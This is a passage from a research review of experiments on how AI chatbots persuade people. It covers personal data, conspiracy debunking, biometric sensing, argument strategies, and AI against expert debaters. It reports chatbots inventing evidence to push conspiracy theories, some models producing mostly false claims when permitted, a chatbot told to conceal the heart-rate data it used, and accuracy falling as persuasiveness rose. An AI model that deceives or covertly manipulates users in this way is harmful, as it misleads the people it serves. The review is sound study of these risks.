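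The eleven estimates in the table are consistent with personal data giving a single small benefit that doesn't depend on the method. Cochran's Q, a standard measure of disagreement between estimates, is about 10, which is what one would expect if all eleven conditions had the same true effect and differed only through sampling error. The average is higher for the four conditions with a reward model (0.67 points) than for the other seven (0.36), but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

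The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points across the conditions and 8.5 points for conversations without personal data. Personalisation made a conversation about 5 per cent more persuasive. Other changes mattered much more. Two versions of GPT-4o, identical except for the training OpenAI had given them after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points, about eight times the gain from personal data.

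The 0.43 points measure only what the data added to ordinary conversation. The method that put data in the prompt used only participants' opinions and their reasons for them, which they might well have mentioned anyway.

### Polish voters and a chatbot without their details

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. In the election experiments, the chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates over three rounds of conversation. In the United States and Canada, its instructions included which candidate the participant intended to vote for, how strongly they preferred that candidate on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely they were to vote and which issue they cared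 about most. Participants also wrote why the issue mattered to them and what they thought of the candidate's position on it.

The Polish experiment, with 2,118 participants, included a version of the chatbot without personalisation. The full version moved people's preferences by about 5 points towards the candidate it supported, either the liberal Rafał Trzaskowski or the conservative Karol Nawrocki. According to Yazan and colleagues, the version without personalisation did not have a significantly different effect.

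An earlier analysis had suggested the opposite. Yazan and colleagues report that when Lin and colleagues looked at which strategies accompanied the most persuasion in their experiments, personalisation ranked first. But that analysis was correlational. For instance, participants who are open to persuasion may say more about themselves, which gives the chatbot more information to use. When the researchers removed personalisation at random, they detected no loss of persuasiveness.

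The supplement also reports how people said they would vote. With the full chatbot, arguing for Trzaskowski rather than Nawrocki raised Trzaskowski's share of the intended first-round vote by 9.5 percentage points. Without personalisation, the effect was 1.8 points smaller, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 points smaller to 4.7 points larger. The corresponding effect for Nawrocki was 6.3 points, and it was 0.4 points larger without personalisation, with an interval from 5.3 points smaller to 6.2 points larger. The experiment therefore found no evidence that using personal data won votes, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit ten times the size found in Britain.

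Turnout is the one outcome on which personalisation seemed to matter. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the full chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points when it argued for their candidate rather than his rival. This gain disappeared without personalisation, and the difference was significant. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the estimated effect of personalisation was in the opposite direction, but it was not significant. Two other versions, one that avoided facts and one that the researchers call "non-specific", also lost most or all of the gain among Trzaskowski's supporters. Since three quite different changes all appeared to reduce the gain, the most likely explanation is that the full version did unusually well by chance.

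To check whether the two chatbots behaved differently, Lin and colleagues had two language models score every conversation for 27 persuasion strategies. Removing personalisation reduced personalisation itself, along with empathetic listening, storytelling, relatable hypothetical examples and efforts to build rapport. Because the chatbots differed substantially, the lack of a clear effect is more informative. If there had been an effect, however, it would have been hard to tell whether it came from the personal data or from the friendlier manner that accompanied them.

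### The same arguments in a personal setting

Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the arguments and varying only their presentation. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city that planned an automatic flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

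For some participants, the assistant framed its points in terms of their work, studies or hobbies. The researchers independently varied its tone between neutral and warm. The warm version used greetings, praise for the question and emojis. The neutral assistant that made no personal references was the most persuasive, lowering confidence in the experts by 11.8 points. The drop was 4.2 points with personal references alone, 4.0 with warmth alone and 8.2 with both. The 8.2-point drop did not differ significantly from the 11.8-point drop.

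Personal references reduced persuasion by 7.6 points when the assistant was neutral (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 14.2). When it was warm, they seemed to increase persuasion by about 4 points, but that increase was not statistically significant. Yazan and colleagues suggest that remarks about a person's hobbies suit a warm assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one. They also point out that the references made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments. Dilution can't fully explain the result, because the warm assistant's answers grew by the same amount without becoming less persuasive.

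Each condition had only about 100 people, so the pattern needs replication. A difference had to reach about 6.6 points to be significant, so the true loss, if there is one, is probably smaller than 7.6 points. The assistant had a large and similar effect on decisions in all four conditions. Between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Personal references made no detectable difference to what people chose, even if they affected confidence in the experts.

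### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A profile is fixed before the conversation starts, but a person's reactions change from one message to the next. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to use these changes by giving a chatbot readings from the participant's body. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they had chosen from a list. In two of these conversations, the model received figures at every turn for how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied while they listened and replied. The researchers also told it to infer the participant's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the session.

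Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over all four conversations, the signals were associated with an extra shift in opinion of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a 7-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without, so the odds of moving were about three times as high with the signals.

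These effects are large for such a small study, and it is doubtful that the signals caused them. In the conversations without sensing, Wei and colleagues removed both the readings and the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. When the chatbot had both, an average of 68 per cent of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent when it had neither, and the conversations were slightly shorter. Perhaps people find a chatbot more persuasive when it makes statements instead of asking questions. A better control would keep the instructions and give the chatbot another person's heartbeat. If that worked equally well, the readings would have contributed nothing.

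In a pilot test, judges compared replies written with the readings, the instructions, both or neither. They saw signs that the replies were adapted to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both, but in only 38 with the instructions alone and 7 with the readings alone. So the combination clearly changed the replies. The test does not show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly, or that people were persuaded because it did.

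After participants learned of the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive overall, and the ratings advantage it gained from using the signals shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points. Their shifts in opinion did not drop in the same way. Since everyone learned about the sensing at the same stage, the fall in ratings could be due to fatigue or familiarity, though it came suddenly at the halfway point. If the disclosure did cause the fall, it changed what people thought of the chatbot more than how much the chatbot influenced them.

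### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different comparison groups. The headline figure from Salvi and colleagues, 81 per cent higher odds, compares GPT-4 with humans, while Hackenburg and colleagues compare chatbots with and without data about the person. Comparing GPT-4 with and without such data lowers the Salvi figure to 49 per cent.

The outcomes still differ, since one study reports odds and the other reports points, but a rough conversion is possible. In one analysis, GPT-4 with personal data beat human opponents by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. On the log-odds scale, about two-thirds of its advantage over humans came from the data. Applying that share to 0.36 gives 0.24 points, or 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The same method gives a confidence interval of about 0.3 to 12 points, which includes most of the British interval of 0.22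 to 0.64, so the two results are statistically compatible.

The estimate of 6 points is still about fourteen times as large as 0.43. Chance probably accounts for some of this. Salvi and colleagues had 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 conditions. At that level of precision, the personal data had to raise the odds by about 46 per cent to produce a significant difference, so any significant benefit they found was bound to look large. Wei and colleagues found a shift of 0.57 points, or about 9.5 points on the longer scale. Chance may also have inflated this estimate, since its interval begins at 1 point on that scale.

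The strength of people's opinions explains less of these results than one might expect. Personal data failed to help with Polish voters choosing a president, which fits the idea that such data work mainly on weakly held views. But the data should then have worked well on the ordinary policy questions in the British study, where the gain was under a point, and on a fictional flood barrier about which nobody had a prior opinion. In the flood-barrier experiment, personal references did not help and may have done harm, though it remains unclear whether the background information would have helped if the assistant had been free to choose different arguments.

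The type of data doesn't explain the pattern either, at least not in the simple sense that richer data persuade better. In the American debates, GPT-4 had six demographic facts about the person. The more elaborate British methods used most of the same kinds of fact and added the person's ideology, rating and stated reasons, but the measured gain was much smaller. None of these experiments supplied personality traits or moral values, so Teeny and Matz's claim that psychological characteristics are what matter remains untested in conversation.

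A more promising explanation is that the experiments differed in how much the chatbot could learn about people without the personal data. In the debates, participants argued for a side chosen at random, so their messages were a poor guide to what they thought. The six facts may have been the best information GPT-4 had about them. In the British conversations, people could give their own views, and a profile would often have repeated what they said. GPT-4 also had only three short messages, so choosing the right argument at the outset would have mattered more than in a seven-turn conversation. If this is correct, personal data should help most when the chatbot must be brief and the person reveals little, and should help less as the person explains their own views. An experiment could test this by varying the personal data, the length of the chatbot's messages and whether participants argue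 for their own opinions.

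## How well chatbots adapt to a person's own reasons

The 0.43-point gain from personal data does not include any effect of a chatbot tailoring its replies to the reasons a person gives during the conversation.

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that NASA must have faked the Moon landings, because the flag flutters in the film and there is no wind on the Moon. A generic reply would be that the Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and that the Soviet Union never disputed the landings. A reply to his own reason would be that a rod along the top edge held the flag out, and that the cloth kept swinging after the astronauts let go because there was no air to slow it down. Both replies are accurate, and neither depends on his age or political party. If his belief rests on the flag, the generic reply doesn't address his reason for it. It might still persuade him, because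 if he accepts that the rocks are real, he may decide that the flag must have some innocent explanation.

### Talking to people who believe conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether a chatbot can change firmly held beliefs by answering people's own evidence. They suspected that earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had failed because they were too generic. Two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence, and both may know more about it than the sceptic who argues with them. The experiment had four steps:

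1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, in their own words, and gave their evidence for it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped anyone who gave a rating below 50.
3. Some participants, chosen at random, had a three-round conversation in which the model tried to talk them out of the belief. It had their explanation and rating from the start. The control group chatted with it about an unrelated topic.
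4. Everyone rated the statement again. Those in the first of the two studies did so once more after ten days and after two months.

In the first study, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points relative to the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the reduction was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). This is about a fifth of people's initial belief. In the first study, 27 per cent of those who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Average belief among those who had discussed their theory did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and either follow-up. The effect was smaller for people who said the theory was central to how they understood the world, and was 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4) for those who gave the theory the highest importance rating. According to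 Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false.

These figures come from the original publication, which contained errors. In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the analysis had not screened participants quite as the paper described, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. That September the researchers released a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the researchers still report a fall of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk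 conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

The comparison with an unrelated chat measures the effect of the whole conversation, including its facts, length and demands on attention as well as its fit to the person. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* used a more demanding control. A few days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, it tested a five-turn conversation on 789 Americans, some of whom thought the attack was staged or an inside job. The conversation reduced belief in these theories by 0.38 standard deviations compared with a control group whose members either discussed an irrelevant topic or read a fact sheet about the attack. A fact sheet can't answer a person's particular suspicions, but it also contains less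 text and takes less time than a conversation, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring either.

A meta-analysis of debunking studies, described in PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, also found larger effects when the arguments addressed the specific belief that researchers later measured. However, these arguments were matched to the topic and not necessarily to each person's reasons, since everyone with doubts about vaccines could have received the same one.

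### Removing parts of the approach

Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the facts* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the debunking conversation. GPT-4 reduced belief even when participants knew it aimed to change their minds, when they were asked to debate it, when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its explanations short. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade without counterevidence. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* news feature, the chatbot in that version relied on appeals such as telling people that their belief harms others.

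The experiment is good evidence that these conversations need facts to persuade people. *Just the facts* also concludes that the facts work because they address a person's specific reasons, but the failure of the chatbot without counterevidence can't show that. Removing all the evidence takes away general evidence for the moon landing, such as the rocks, as well as answers to a particular doubt, such as the rod in the flag. To test whether addressing a person's own reasons matters, researchers would have to keep the amount and quality of evidence constant and change whose reasons it answers, for instance by giving the chatbot another believer's explanation of the same theory.

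Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a person seems to matter little. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the chatbot, GPT-4o, wrote like a human. Neither change made a significant difference, even though 45 per cent of the expert group later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was a person. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a 2026 paper, concludes that chatbots succeed despite people's awareness that they are AI. The two papers differ on whether the AI label makes chatbots less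 persuasive, but neither supports the idea that the label is the reason they persuade.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tailored conversations to people's values, which none of the studies with supplied profiles had done. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 US election. One chatbot tailored its information to the participant's specific claim. Another also took account of the claim but tailored its arguments to the participant's values. Both reduced belief compared with an unrelated conversation and with a bare statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. This study comes closest so far to testing, in conversation, Teeny and Matz's view that psychological characteristics are what count, and its results don't support that view. They don't rule out a small benefit from tailoring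 to values, because the participants were divided among several groups in two experiments.

### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

A chatbot can also use what a person says to strengthen a false belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. One participant thought there was a 49 per cent chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported this suspicion with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. After a further conversation that corrected the false claims, it fell to 10 per cent.

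The table gives average changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. A claim counts as false if an automated fact-check scored it below 40 out of 100.

| Chatbot | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
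| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The last three models and GPT-5.2 all had explicit permission to invent evidence, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The study had no control group that chatted about something else, so Costello and colleagues rely on earlier experiments, in which such groups hardly changed their beliefs.

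On average, then, the chatbots were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for what was true. People in the first study rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and the chatbot as more collaborative, when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. The chatbot arguing for the theory was agreeing with something they already half believed, whereas the debunking chatbot had to contradict them. But very large changes in that study were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory, with 16 per cent of people moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for the theory.

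The instruction to use only accurate arguments worked in two ways. In about 15 per cent of conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, often because it set out the facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. It could still mislead by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context.

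People also seemed more careful about what they would say in public. In the study with the four newer models, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. The share who would publish a post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the chatbot argued against it. When the chatbot argued for the theory, the share rose by at most about 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

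In the first study, correcting the false claims reduced belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The new beliefs could therefore be changed, but the conditions were unusually favourable for correction. The correction came within minutes of the conversation, from a chatbot with access to the first one's claims, and participants learned that they had been misled.

### Working out what a listener knows and wants

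In the conspiracy experiments, people wrote down their reasons before the argument began, but a persuader usually has to discover those reasons. This takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to understand other people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game to test whether a model can use that ability to plan a persuasive conversation.

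In the game, the persuader must get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects. The target knows only five, and at first prefers a different proposal from the one the persuader wants. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, while the target prefers C and values both safety and fast development. If the target learns that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, it switches to A. If it learns everything, it chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal those two facts and withhold others. In one version of the game the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in the other it has to ask.

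In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. The persuaders were 124 people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. When the persuaders could see the target's knowledge and values, o3 succeeded in 65 per cent of games and people in 22 per cent. When they had to ask about them, o3 succeeded in 6 per cent and people in 29 per cent. Revealing facts at random would have worked in up to about 10 per cent of games. In the games where persuaders had to ask, o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5), which is a poor strategy when revealing too many facts loses the game.

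In the second experiment, people replaced the program as targets, with assigned values and a bonus for choosing well. When the persuader had to ask about the target's knowledge and values, o3 succeeded in 51 per cent of games, up from 6 per cent with the program, and human persuaders succeeded in 34 per cent. With only about 40 games each, the gap between o3 and humans could be due to chance, but o3's rise is far too large for that. In a third experiment people kept their own values, and o3 again persuaded more often than humans did. Its lead was statistically significant in the games where it could see the target's knowledge and values.

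Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade without planning around another mind. People volunteer information that the program would not have revealed, respond to rhetoric, and don't always work out which option serves them best. A model can therefore do well by talking fluently and reacting to their replies. It is less certain that o3 lacks an understanding of minds. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it could have failed against the program because it was bad at planning several steps ahead, or because the program was so uncooperative. Newer models may also do better.

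In the debunking experiments, GPT-4 Turbo received each believer's evidence in advance, much as o3 was sometimes shown the target's state of mind in the game. The large effects in those experiments show that a model can make good use of reasons it has been given. They provide little evidence about whether it would have got those reasons from someone who had not yet stated them.

### Simulated listeners

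Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, some researchers have language models play the audience. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as persuaders in nearly 700 scenarios, including debates, counselling and everyday requests. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played the listener based on a written profile of personality, speaking style and other traits. It then scored the persuader's performance from 1 to 9.

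Normally the persuader could not see the profile. When it could, and was told to use it to plan its approach, its persuasion score rose by 18 per cent on average, or roughly 0.9 points on the nine-point scale. An inaccurate profile made little difference to the score, so the gain came at least partly from the profile's accuracy. Personal data made the British political conversations about 5 per cent more persuasive. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since one is a share of a judge's score and the other a share of a measured change in opinion, but there are good reasons to think the simulation exaggerates the effect.

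The main limitation is that the simulated client's responses are based on the profile. In one counselling case, the profile describes the client as results-oriented, and the persuader recommends keeping a journal. Han and colleagues count this as a poor match because journalling brings no quick results. A real person who calls himself results-oriented might enjoy keeping a journal, have tried it already, or care only about whether he can afford a therapist. His profile captures a small part of what will persuade him. The simulated client is based on little else, so a persuader who reads the profile knows most of what will persuade the client. Using one model to play the client and act as judge could add to the problem, because both roles are likely to rely on the same assumptions about how such a person should react.

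Han and colleagues checked their simulation against five volunteers, who wrote profiles of themselves and had 50 conversations with a persuader. The persuader then talked to simulated versions of them. The average scores were similar, and the scores for paired conversations had correlations of 0.45 to 0.50. But DeepSeek scored the human conversations too, so the check did not establish whether the volunteers had changed their minds.

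Other evidence suggests that models misjudge what changes people's minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair containing one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

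κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the real posters about 59 per cent of the time (kappa 0.18), and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, about 54 per cent (kappa 0.08).

Low agreement alone proves little, since another person might also struggle to guess what would convince a stranger. The differences between what people and models responded to are more revealing. Both favoured longer replies and replies with links, but people were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. People also responded to confident wording, which had no detectable effect on the models. Compared with people, the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs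 of credibility.

The preference for familiar material could make personalisation look more valuable than it is. A tailored argument often repeats a listener's own concerns and vocabulary, which may impress a simulated listener more than a real one, who has heard them before. This is a conjecture, because Chen and colleagues did not test tailored arguments. To test it, researchers could have a persuader talk to both real people and simulations of them, with the people's profiles provided in only some conversations. They would then ask the people themselves whether they had changed their minds. If the profiles helped much more with the simulations than with the people, the difference would show how much simulated audiences exaggerate the benefit of personalisation.

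## Experiments that vary the kind of argument

In the large British study, personal data added little to the persuasive effect. The researchers also tested whether the kind of argument mattered by randomly giving each chatbot one of eight instructions.

### Eight instructions

Before the study, there was good reason to expect psychological strategies to work. Theories of politically motivated reasoning hold that people judge evidence by whether it suits their own side, so facts alone should do little to persuade someone on the other side. Appealing to that person's values or feelings might work better. Hackenburg and colleagues turned three such approaches into instructions.

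Moral reframing, which argues from values the listener already holds, had a reputation for reaching people across political divides. For example, a campaigner might defend higher fuel duty to someone who cares about loyalty to her country by saying it would reduce dependence on foreign oil. The chatbot was told to find out which values shaped the person's outlook and then present the policy as a way to uphold them.

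Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning. The canvasser asks open questions, listens without judging, and only then makes a case. In a field experiment published in 2016, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that these conversations durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. The chatbot had to follow the same order, offering evidence or anecdotes only once it understood the person's view.

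Storytelling relies on the idea that people absorbed in a narrative raise fewer objections to it. The chatbot had to open with an emotional story about someone it had recently spoken to online. It invented the story, since no such person existed.

The information instruction reflected a rival view, that people move somewhat towards new evidence whatever their loyalties. It told the chatbot to lead with facts the person was unlikely to know, cite studies and experts, and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. The social norms instruction told it to stress that people like the listener support the policy. A debate instruction, drawn from research on speeches in the British parliament, asked for many different reasons and a rebuttal of every objection. Another instruction described all six strategies and let the chatbot mix them, and the plain instruction told it only to be as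 persuasive as possible.

The table shows how many points each instruction gained or lost relative to the plain one. The averages over all studies have 95 per cent confidence intervals of about ±0.45 points. The last two columns come from the third study, which used GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o.

| Instruction | Effect, all studies | Effect, third study | Checkable claims per conversation, third study |
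|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixture | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Relative to the control group, the plain instruction, which named no strategy, moved people by 8.34 points and the information instruction by 10.60, which is 27 per cent more. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction but still moved people by about 7.6 and 6.8 points respectively (8.34 minus their shortfalls).

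Much of the loss from moral reframing comes from the third study. When only the other results are pooled, the loss shrinks to about 0.46 points and is no longer statistically significant, whereas the loss from deep canvassing is still nearly a point. The models in the third study were mostly newer and made more factual claims even under the plain instruction. Perhaps telling a model to do something other than present facts reduces its persuasiveness more when the model is good at presenting them.

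To check whether the models had followed their instructions, the researchers used GPT-4o to grade 1,000 conversations for each strategy. Under every instruction, the requested strategy received the highest average grade. No humans checked these grades, so they show only that one model's grades matched the instructions given to another.

### Counting and checking claims

The researchers suspected that the information instruction worked because it led the chatbots to state more facts. They had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from the chatbots' messages, leaving out anything obvious or widely known. "Fuel duty raises £25 billion a year" would count, whether or not the figure is right, but "drivers dislike paying tax" would not. This produced 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional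 fact-checkers repeated the work on 198 messages. Their average claim counts correlated with the model's at 0.87, and their accuracy scores at 0.84.

The researchers compared the eight instructions within each study and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.38). They estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models that kept their developers' own training.

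The slope does not show that adding one claim to a conversation adds 0.30 points. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions caused the differences in persuasion, but each instruction changed tone, structure and subject matter as well as the number of claims. In the third study, the instruction to use social norms produced nearly eight more claims per conversation than the plain instruction. At 0.30 points each, those claims should have added 2.3 points, but persuasion was 0.9 points lower than with the plain instruction. Statistics about how many people support a policy may be worse reasons to support it than facts about what it does.

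By contrast, the reward model, which picked the most promising of several draft replies, increased persuasion more than the number of added claims would predict. It added only 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations but 2.32 points of persuasion, or about 2 points per claim. It must have selected for something besides the number of claims, such as better claims or clearer writing.

Participants' own ratings support this conclusion, since the instructions that left people feeling they had learned a lot were also the most persuasive. The ratings avoid any bias in how GPT-4o counts claims, but people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned something.

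Removing facts tests their importance more directly than comparing strategies does. In the Polish election experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot told to avoid facts and evidence was much less persuasive than the full version. Similarly, GPT-4 had no effect in the debunking experiment without counterevidence. In both cases, part of the loss could have come from weak material that the chatbot used in place of facts. But the results agree across two very different subjects, a presidential election and conspiracy theories.

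### The cost in accuracy

In the British study, 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy. This share fell when models made more claims. Under the information instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and the accurate share dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. For GPT-4.5 it dropped from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. A person talking to GPT-4o under the information instruction therefore received roughly 15 accurate claims instead of 8, but also about 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

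Other changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. For instance, the share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the less persuasive August 2024 version. The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations most likely to persuade, given the chatbot, instruction, training and use of personal data. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had initially disagreed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent in the average conversation.

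Fine-tuning the open models on persuasive conversations raised the share of their claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points without detectably changing their persuasiveness, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness is not inevitable.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims accounted for the persuasion, since invented evidence can be made more striking than real evidence. They told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. Its conversations with 1,840 people were 0.73 points less persuasive than those under the ordinary information instruction, with a confidence interval from 1.74 points less to 0.28 points more.

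The experiment shows that permission to lie did not help this model much, but it can't show how persuasive a chatbot would be if it lied freely, because the model hardly lied more than usual. The share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, from about 25 to 27 per cent. If the model made the usual nine claims per conversation, that is about one extra falsehood in every four conversations.

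The researchers also compared conditions that had the same total number of claims but different numbers of false ones. More false claims were not associated with more persuasion in any of the studies, and they were associated with significantly less in two of the four sets of conversations. The strongest negative association was in the first set, which included some very small models. Small models make more mistakes and are also less persuasive for other reasons, so that result is weak evidence that false claims themselves reduce persuasion.

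The evidence therefore favours the view that false claims are mostly a by-product of producing many claims quickly, though this probably depends on the subject. Both sides of a dispute about fuel duty have plenty of true facts to draw on, so a chatbot gains little by inventing more. Far fewer true facts support a conspiracy theory, and GPT-4o's persuasive effect fell by about a third when it had to argue for one using accurate facts.

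### Against debaters and canvassers

If the amount of information matters, a chatbot should have an advantage over even very skilled people, who can't type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies of opinion change, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated one of ten policy positions, then had a text conversation with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The AI was one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It always used the information strategy, while the human persuaders could argue as they liked.

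The researchers sought out skilled opponents. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All of these groups except the ordinary online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000.

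| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues. In the first two studies, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and none exceeded the AI's average effect. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

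The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. They became an estimated 1 point more persuasive, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The AI's lead over them went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it, if each figure compares the debaters with the AI in the same study. (The 4.6 in the table uses an average for the AI over all three studies.)

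These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped debaters from pasting in prepared paragraphs. Canvassers couldn't use their voice or in-person manner, which may be part of their skill.

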